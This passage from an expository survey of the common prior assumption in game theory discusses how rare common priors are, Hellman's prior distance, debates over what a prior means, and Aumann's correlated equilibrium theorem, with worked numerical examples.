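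The asset example shows why beliefs generated by a common prior cannot approach some limits. Chen and colleagues prove that beliefs can approach a limit in this sense only if whatever is common belief at the limit becomes almost common belief as they approach it. Players with a common prior would therefore need almost common belief that each expects to gain about 1/6 from the sale. The bound on disagreement under common p-belief rules this out when p is close to 1.

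Chen and colleagues also compare whole models instead of the beliefs at single states, and find that models with a common prior are again nowhere dense, even when beliefs are compared level by level. They conclude that no general approximation argument can justify assuming a common prior, although a model with one may still predict behaviour well in a particular game.

### Choosing posteriors at random

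We can also keep the states and partitions fixed and vary only the posteriors, instead of adding copies of states. Nyarko (2010) did this in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine* for games in which each player has one of several types and beliefs about the other players' types. The set of beliefs that fit a common prior has Lebesgue measure zero, so posteriors drawn from any continuous distribution fit one with probability zero.

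Counting free probabilities shows how much a common prior restricts players' posteriors. Gul's weather example has two players with two types each, and each type's posterior covers two states, so four probabilities describe all the posteriors. A prior over the four states has only three free probabilities, since they must sum to one. The posteriors that come from a common prior therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. With ten players of two types each, the posteriors have 10,220 free probabilities and the prior only 1,023. Nyarko proved that the ratio of the prior's free probabilities to the posteriors' tends to zero as the number of players grows.

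Hellman and Samet showed that for partitions in general the answer depends on whether the partitions are *tight*. Partitions with a single component are tight if giving any player any further information would break up the component. The dealer's partitions in the card example are not tight. If player 2 also learned whether the card is α, the cell {α, β, γ} would split into {α} and {β, γ}, but all four cards would still be in one component. After that split the partitions are tight, because only one cell joins α to β, only one joins β to γ, and only one joins γ to δ.

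| | After the split | Dealer's partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's cells | {α, β}, {γ, δ} | {α, β}, {γ, δ} |
| Player 2's cells | {α}, {β, γ}, {δ} | {α, β, γ}, {δ} |
| Total number of cells | 5 | 4 |
| Free probabilities in the posteriors | 3 | 4 |
| Free probabilities in a prior | 3 | 3 |
| Tight? | Yes | No |
| Posteriors with a common prior | All | Almost none |

Suppose the players have strange posteriors on the tight partitions. Player 1 gives α and β the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and treats γ and δ as equally likely, while player 2 gives β and γ the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Working along the chain, we give α, β, γ and δ the weights 9, 1, 4 and 4, then divide by 18 to get a common prior. This works for any positive posteriors on these partitions, because only one path connects each pair of states and so the required ratios cannot conflict.

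With the dealer's partitions, a common prior requires the ratio of α's probability to β's to be the same for both players. Suppose that player 1 treats the two cards in each cell as equally likely, and that player 2 treats β and γ as equally likely. Any common prior must then give all four cards the same probability, so player 2 must give α a probability of exactly 1/3 in the cell {α, β, γ}. If player 2 gives α 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, there is no common prior.

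Hellman and Samet's proof generalises this argument. If partitions with one component are not tight, we can split one player's cell and still have one component. If the posteriors in the new cells are positive, they allow at most one common prior, which determines how that player must divide probability between the two parts of the old cell. Any other division, however slightly different, leaves the players without a common prior.

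Hellman and Samet show that in a finite structure with one component, n players and m states, the players' partitions have at most (n − 1)m + 1 cells in total, and are tight exactly when they have that many. When every combination of the players' types is a possible state, as in most economic models, the total is always below this maximum, except in trivial cases. In these models, posteriors that come from a common prior are therefore always exceptional.

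Even with tight partitions, the result can be weaker when players are certain of particular states. Suppose player 1 is certain of α on learning {α, β}, player 2 is certain of β on learning {β, γ}, and player 1 treats γ and δ as equally likely. A common prior must give β probability zero because player 1 rules it out in favor of α. It must then give γ probability zero because player 2 considers γ impossible relative to β, and δ probability zero because player 1 considers it as likely as γ. The players share a prior, but it assigns probability one to α and cannot generate their beliefs in cells that don't contain α.

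A common prior restricts beliefs even less in infinite structures. The even chain has tight partitions, and any positive posteriors on them have a common improper prior, though its weights often sum to infinity. Hellman and Samet's result for countably many states counts these improper priors as common priors.

Lipman explained how common priors can be rare even though there is always one nearby. Nyarko's posteriors must fit a prior on a given set of states, while Lipman can add states and information. Rarity counts against the common prior assumption only when the players' probabilities aren't tied together by something like the odds of a real lottery. Even then, the players may come very close to having a common prior.

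### Almost common priors

Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how close players come to sharing a prior. With two players, we find the closest pair of priors, one from each player's prior set. The *prior distance*, δ, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state. It is also the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. It is zero exactly when the players share a prior. With more players, we look for the distribution that is nearest on average to all their prior sets.

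Hellman proved that if each player's best and worst payoffs in a bet differ by at most 2, the players cannot all expect to gain more than δ in every state. With two players, we can shift player 1's payoffs by a constant so that they lie between −1 and 1. The expected values of these payoffs under the two nearest priors can then differ by at most 2δ, the sum of the absolute differences between the priors' probabilities. If both players always expected to gain more than δ, the expected values would differ by more than 2δ. Conversely, a theorem about the distance between convex sets implies that some bet gives every player an expected gain of at least δ.

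In the asset example, each player has only one prior. Player 1 assigns probability 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, and player 2 assigns 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b. The priors differ by 1/3 at each state, so the prior distance is 1/3. A bet in which player 1 wins one unit at a and loses one at b gives both players an expected gain of exactly 1/3. The sale at 3/2 has half these stakes, so each player expects to gain 1/6.

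Gul's players are much closer to having a common prior. Their nearest priors are as follows.

| State | Player 1's nearest prior | Player 2's nearest prior |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 5/22 | 4/22 |
| β | 5/22 | 6/22 |
| γ | 6/22 | 6/22 |
| δ | 6/22 | 6/22 |

The prior distance is 1/22. In the earlier bet on the weather, each player expected to gain 1, and each player's best and worst payoffs differed by 44. The bound on the expected gain is half that difference times the prior distance, or 22 × 1/22 = 1, so no bet with these stakes could give each player a larger expected gain.

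The prior distance also limits open disagreement. If two players' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ. If their expectations of a quantity between 0 and M are common knowledge, those differ by at most δM. In Gul's example, the quantity Y lies between 0 and 0.22, so the players' expectations can differ by at most 0.01, which is exactly how much they differ, at 0.11 and 0.12.

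Hellman interprets the bound as a transaction cost, since a fee that exceeds δ times the stakes is enough to stop every such bet. If the prior distance were one in a billion, each player could expect to gain a dollar only by risking about a billion, so limited budgets would also stop these bets. Hellman's bound shows that betting and open disagreement remain limited without a common prior when the prior distance is small. In these cases, it contradicts an argument economists sometimes use to defend the common prior assumption, that without it a model can produce almost any outcome.

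Gul's example helps to reconcile these results. All its posteriors are positive, so the players' beliefs match those under a common prior up to any finite level. The players still have no common prior, because one equation between the four probabilities fails. The two sides of that equation differ only slightly, so the players can gain little by betting on their differences in belief. But a match up to any finite level does not imply a small prior distance. The asset example has such a match too, and its prior distance is 1/3.

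### More information and less disagreement

Hellman also proved that the prior distance never increases when players receive more information. When a player's cell splits, the old posterior is a mixture of the new ones, so every old prior is still a prior for that player. Enlarging the players' sets of priors cannot increase the distance between them.

In Hellman's example, player 1 starts with probability 1/9 on each of states 1 to 6 and 1/6 on each of states 7 and 8. Player 2 starts with 1/16 on each of states 1 to 4 and 3/16 on each of states 5 to 8. The prior distance is 7/36, or about 0.19. Then player 1 learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and player 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each player now considers the states in the set they learned equally likely, so the uniform distribution is a common prior and the prior distance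 is zero.

If all the posteriors are positive, enough information always produces a common prior. With n players, m states and k cells at the start, it takes at most (n − 1)m − k + 1 steps, where each step splits at least one cell. This bound does not depend on the prior distance. In Gul's example it is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, so any further information is enough. For instance, if player 1 learns player 2's probability for rain whenever it is dry, the cell {γ, δ} splits in two. The common prior then assigns probability 2/9 to each of τ, β and δ, and 3/9 to γ.

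Hellman describes this as showing that more information never increases commonly known disagreement, but that is true only of the structure as a whole. Suppose there are three states and the players have no information. Player 1 gives the states probabilities 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, and player 2 gives them 0.98, 0.001 and 0.019, so the prior distance is 0.018. Now somebody announces publicly whether the first state is the true one. If it is, the players agree completely, so the new structure as a whole has a common prior that gives the first state probability one, and its prior distance is zero. If it is not, it is common knowledge that player 1 gives the second state a probability of 0.95 and player 2 gives it 0.05. The prior distance within that component is 0.9, fifty times the distance before the announcement.

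## What a prior means when there was no earlier stage

The tests and measures so far check only whether some distribution would generate the players' posteriors, and that distribution need not describe a real past. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, give an example where it does. Two firms may each take one soil sample from a tract of land that may contain oil, and both know from published experiments how common oil is and how the samples depend on it. The firms start with the same information and then learn different things. The states that did not occur are results the samples could really have shown.

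Often there is no such past. Two people may have opinions about a politician's honesty, and about each other's opinions, without ever having had the same information. The states other than the actual one then only describe what these people believe about each other. Game theorists call the firms' situation *asymmetric information* and the two people's situation *incomplete information*. An argument for a common prior that works for the firms may not work for the two people.

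### The same information and different beliefs

If nobody had published any experiments, each firm would start from its own estimate of how common oil is. Defenders of the common prior assumption hold that rational firms would still reach the same estimate, because people's probabilities should differ only if their information does. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi described the shared distribution as the estimate of an outside observer who has only the information that all the players have in common.

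In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann asks why economists let each person have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, when Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, derives both from a single person's choices. He answers that tastes are inherently personal, but that we can ask an expert for a probability and can criticise people whose probabilities reflect wishful thinking. He therefore sees no rational basis for different probabilities among people "who have always been fed precisely the same information". Assuming a common prior also lets economists study the effects of information separately from other sources of disagreement.

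Stephen Morris collected objections to these arguments in a 1995 essay, *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. One is that Savage's axioms require each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another but do not determine what they should be. Suppose two people watch the same tosses of a bent coin. One starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, this person's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The other starts out more confident that the coin is nearly fair and arrives at (h + 10)/(n + 20). After ten tosses with seven heads, their probabilities are 0.67 and 0.57, even though both have conditioned correctly on the same tosses.

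Aumann can reply that the two must have had different information before the first toss, or else one of them had no good reason for their prior. But we cannot determine which one by conditioning. The reply needs a further principle that picks out a single rational prior, and the dispute is about whether there is one.

Another defence relies on Savage's point that reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, for example, both people give heads a probability of about 0.70. This supports a common prior for events that people have watched many times, but gives little support for one about new products or unprecedented political events, where large disagreements are most likely. Even with a long record, the defence works only if people agree about which past cases resemble the present one.

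Aumann also suggests adding to Savage's theory an axiom that rational, risk-averse people with precisely the same information never bet against each other. But people with the same information and different probabilities can always find a bet that both expect to gain from, so the axiom restates the common prior assumption instead of deriving it from something weaker. "The same information" also needs care, because Halpern and Kets showed that people who hear the same words can rule out different states.

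Aumann concedes that the common prior is the only part of his 1987 model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, even though he calls equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view in the same paper.

### Where different priors could come from

If rational people can have different priors, we can ask how they got them. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), by the economist Robin Hanson, uses this question to argue for common priors. Suppose two sisters have the same information about a new business. The older gives it a 0.7 probability of succeeding and the younger gives it 0.4, because the older is optimistic by temperament and the younger is pessimistic. Each could have had the other's temperament.

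Hanson gives each person a *pre-prior*, a distribution that covers ordinary events and also which priors people end up with. A person is *pre-rational* if conditioning the pre-prior on everyone's actual priors gives that person's own prior. In symbols, for person i and event E,

q_i(E | everyone's priors) = p_i(E),

where q_i is the pre-prior and p_i is the prior.

To be pre-rational, the older sister must have a pre-prior that gives success a probability of 0.7 given that she is the optimist and 0.4 given that the temperaments are swapped. So she must believe that the business is more likely to succeed when she is the optimist. If she thinks that a genetic lottery unrelated to the business assigned the temperaments, she must give success the same probability in both cases, and she cannot be pre-rational.

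The younger sister must likewise believe that her own temperament is evidence about the business and that, once she takes it into account, her sister's is irrelevant. The sisters therefore disagree about where their priors came from. If they shared a pre-prior q, each sister's prior for E would equal q(E | everyone's priors), so their priors would be the same.

Hanson's argument makes it harder to defend different priors as a harmless matter of temperament. But it depends on pre-rationality, which someone who accepts different priors can reject. The older sister might say that she never occupied a standpoint at which she had no temperament, so she has no beliefs about the business from there. Pre-priors may also differ, and then we have to ask why rational people should agree on those. Hanson's argument therefore shows only that pre-rational people who agree enough about the origins of their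 priors must have the same priors.

### The missing stage

With incomplete information, the model starts from the players' present beliefs. Dekel and Gul describe how theorists build a state space from them. We list each player's probabilities for the basic facts, then each player's probabilities for the facts together with the other player's list, and so on without end. If the lists are coherent, and their coherence is common knowledge, each complete list determines a probability distribution over the other player's complete lists. We can then treat each combination of facts and lists as a state. This construction gives each player a partition and posteriors, but no prior.

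Dekel and Gul doubt that Savage's theory, which finds a person's probabilities from their preferences among gambles, can justify adding a prior when there was no earlier stage. To find a player's prior, we would have to ask for preferences that depend on states the player already knows to be false. They illustrate how artificial such states can be with an example in which both players know a fact p, but neither knows whether the other knows it.

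| State | Is p true? | Player 1's cell | Player 2's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (actual) | Yes | {a, b} | {a, c} |
| b | Yes | {a, b} | {b, d} |
| c | Yes | {c, d} | {a, c} |
| d | No | {c, d} | {b, d} |

Both players know that the state is not d. The model still needs d because player 1 thinks the state might be b, and in b player 2 would think it might be d. If each player considers the two states in every cell equally likely, their common prior gives each state probability 1/4, so p has prior probability 3/4. Yet perhaps neither player ever doubted p. In the oil example, the firms could have used a prior of 3/4 to decide how to bet before they took their samples, but here there was no earlier time when anyone held this probability.

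In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul applied this criticism to Aumann's claim about equilibrium. In one of the two interpretations of Aumann's model that Gul distinguishes, the states represent only the players' beliefs about beliefs. Gul argues that the prior stage is then meaningless, so we can interpret neither the common prior assumption nor the conclusion Aumann draws from it. In an earlier draft, which Bonanno and Nehring quote, Gul says that in this case "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting".

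The other interpretation treats the prior as a belief the players really held. According to *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, this is "distinctively non-Bayesian" and makes both the common prior and players' beliefs about their own actions problematic. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, explains that Aumann departs from Savage by including every player's choice in the state, whereas Savage's states leave out what the decision maker chooses. Hédoin agrees with Gul that it is hard to give the common prior any substantive meaning, and proposes replacing it with the idea that the players reason alike.

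### Agreement without a past

In a reply to Gul in the same issue of *Econometrica*, Aumann argued that a common prior expresses the idea that differences in probabilities come from differences in information, and that this idea does not require an actual earlier stage. He appealed to Feinberg's work, which characterises the assumption in terms of the players' current beliefs.

Bonanno and Nehring give the fullest version of this answer. They start with players whose probabilities are all common knowledge. These players have a common prior exactly when their probabilities are the same, a condition we can understand without imagining an earlier stage. For two players with private information, a common prior for the states reachable from the actual one is equivalent to comprehensive agreement, which concerns only their present beliefs. The prior then works like a utility function, which represents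 a person's preferences without being something the person consults.

This answers the charge that the assumption has no meaning, because accepting it means accepting that the players have no commonly believed disagreement of a certain kind. Hellman and Pintér doubt that a distribution can always represent the players' consistency in infinite structures, which is a further reason to treat the condition on present beliefs as the basic one.

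Restating the assumption answers Gul's question about its meaning but leaves open whether a Bayesian must accept it. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 2/3, another gives it 1/3, and this is common knowledge. Under the restated assumption, one of them must change their mind. The argument from equal information no longer supports this, because they may never have had the same information. Nor can we argue that each should have learned from the other's opinion, since the theorem that such exchanges lead to agreement assumes a common prior.

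Bonanno and Nehring extend the common prior to a single person by treating that person at different dates as different players. If the person never forgets anything, a common prior across dates amounts to updating by conditioning, which few Bayesians dispute. Someone who breaks this rule is open to the money pump described earlier. That person bears the whole loss and could avoid it by having consistent beliefs. When two people disagree, an outsider can also make a guaranteed profit, but the two lose the money between them, and each expects to gain. A defender of the common prior who calls this irrational has to explain why rationality applies to the pair as well as to each person in it.

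The restatement also becomes more demanding when we use it to derive results in game theory, because many of these need strong consistency, which requires some beliefs to be true as well as consistent. The earlier condition was that nobody is mistaken about anything and that this is common belief. Bonanno and Nehring show that, for two players in comprehensive agreement, it is enough that everything they commonly believe is true and that it is common belief that neither is wrong about what they commonly believe.

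### What correlated equilibrium needs

Aumann's theorem about equilibrium illustrates what depends on the meaning of the prior. In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device privately recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Aumann's example is a version of the game of chicken. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
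|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the device chooses each combination except bottom and right with probability 1/3. If it recommends top, player 1 considers left and right equally likely, so expects 4 from top and 3.5 from bottom. If it recommends bottom, player 1 knows that player 2 will play left, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6 by playing top. The same reasoning applies to player 2. Each player expects 5 on average. No lottery over the game's Nash equilibria, in which the players choose independently, gives both of them that much.

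Aumann's theorem does not need the device. Each state also specifies every player's action, and a player takes the same action throughout each cell of their information partition, because players know their own actions. If the players have a common prior, and each player's action in every state maximises their expected payoff given their information, then the prior probabilities of the combinations of actions form a correlated equilibrium.

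To prove this, take a player and any rule for replacing the player's actions with others. In each cell, the player expects at least as high a payoff from the original action as from its replacement. Averaging over the cells, as in the proof of the agreement theorem, shows that the player cannot gain by following the rule, as a correlated equilibrium requires. The common prior ensures that every player's average uses the same probabilities.

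With different priors, the argument gives only a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, in which each player may have a different distribution over the combinations of actions. Aumann uses a zero-sum game to show how weak this condition is. In the game, player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

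Player 1 is sure to receive at least 1 by playing top, and player 2 is sure to pay at most 1 by playing left. The game's only correlated equilibrium is top and left. But suppose player 1 avoids top, player 2 avoids left, and each believes that the other's choice will probably suit them. When player 1 plays centre, player 1 gives middle a probability of 2/3 and right 1/3, and so expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, which is more than the 2 expected from top. When player 2 plays middle, player 2 gives centre a probability of 1/3 and bottom 2/3, and also expects to gain 3. Both players expect to win, although one's gain is the other's loss, so the game itself is an agreeable bet. More generally, in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), some subjective correlated equilibrium gives both players expected payoffs as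 close as we like to their highest possible payoffs.

Aumann treats such results as a reason to keep the common prior, since without it the theory predicts very little. This gives economists a reason to want the assumption to be true, but it does not make the assumption a requirement of rationality. Without a common prior, two overconfident poker players can each expect to win.

The theorem's conclusion is about the prior probabilities of combinations of actions, so it also depends on how we read the prior. If a real lottery picked the state, these are the chances that the players will take each combination, and an observer of many plays of the game could check them. If there was no lottery, the players act once, and the distribution includes actions in states that were never possible. In Bonanno and Nehring's version for a single state, the conclusion is only that the players' actual actions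 have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In the game of chicken, this rules out nothing, because the Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise gives every combination positive probability, including 1/9 for bottom and right. In the zero-sum game, it rules out every combination except top and left.

### Priors over one's own actions

Aumann's states include the players' own actions, so the prior gives each player probabilities for their own actions. Aumann explains that the model is written from the viewpoint of an outside observer, who doesn't know what anybody will choose. Players need this viewpoint too, because they have to consider what others expect of them. A player who conditions on their own choice is conditioning on the information that led to it.

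That explanation fails if the same information could lead to different choices. *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty* (Guarino and Tsakas, 2021) studies models in which a player's *type* specifies the player's beliefs about the other player's action and type, but not the player's own action. Suppose Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and each earns 1 if they play U and L or D and R, and nothing otherwise. Each has one type, which considers the other's two actions equally likely. For any number ε from 0 to 1/2, the following distribution is a common prior, because it gives each player the beliefs that their type specifies.

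| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays U** | 1/2 − ε | ε |
| **Ann plays D** | ε | 1/2 − ε |

Either action is rational for either player, and this is common belief. But if ε is 1/2, the players always fail to coordinate under the prior. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because players would disobey such recommendations. Aumann's model excludes this case because Ann's cell includes her action, so when she plays U she would be certain that Bob plays R, and would switch to D. In the model with types, she considers L and R equally likely whatever she does.

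The prior with ε = 1/2 therefore contains a connection between the players' actions that neither player believes in. If we condition it on Ann's choice of U, her probability for R rises from 1/2 to 1, although she has learned nothing about Bob. Eddie Dekel and Marciano Siniscalchi, who identified this problem in 2015, proposed excluding it with a condition called *Action Independence*. It requires that once we condition a common prior on a player's type, also conditioning on that player's action does not change the probabilities for the other player's action and type. In the example, only ε = 1/4 meets the condition. They proved that common belief in rationality leads to a correlated equilibrium under a common prior that meets the condition, and conjectured that a betting test could detect whether such a prior exists.

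Guarino and Tsakas proved the conjecture. They consider only bets from which each type expects the same payoff whatever action that type takes. Otherwise players could influence the bet through their own actions, and the stakes would change how they play the game. A bet is acceptable if nobody ever expects a loss and somebody sometimes expects a gain. At least one common prior satisfies Action Independence exactly when no bet of this restricted kind is acceptable.

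In one example, Bob has two types, one certain that Ann will play U and the other certain that she will play D. Ann has one type, which considers Bob's two types equally likely. The only common prior gives probability 1/2 to U with the first of Bob's types and 1/2 to D with the second, so Bob always predicts Ann correctly. But Ann thinks he is equally likely to be right or wrong, whichever action she plays. If Ann pays Bob 1 when he is right and he pays her 1 when he is wrong, she expects to break even and he expects to win 1. A common prior over types and actions therefore does not rule out a bet on one's own behaviour. If we include Ann's action in her information, as Aumann does, these beliefs have no common prior.

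In the coordination game, one common prior satisfies Action Independence and the others do not, but the test between Ann and Bob cannot detect this. Guarino and Tsakas therefore add an outside observer who does not play and whose beliefs are one of the common priors. Suppose the observer holds the prior with ε = 0, under which the players always coordinate. Ann pays the observer 1 if they coordinate and receives 1 if they do not. She expects to break even, and the observer expects to win 1. Now suppose at least one common prior satisfies Action Independence. Then all of them do if and only if no bet of this kind is acceptable, whichever common prior the observer holds. When all of them do, common belief in rationality leads to a correlated equilibrium whichever common prior we choose.

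In the coordination game, Ann's and Bob's present beliefs are the same for every value of ε. These beliefs are compatible both with a prior under which the players always coordinate and with one under which they never do, so we cannot infer from the existence of a common prior alone whether play will form a correlated equilibrium.
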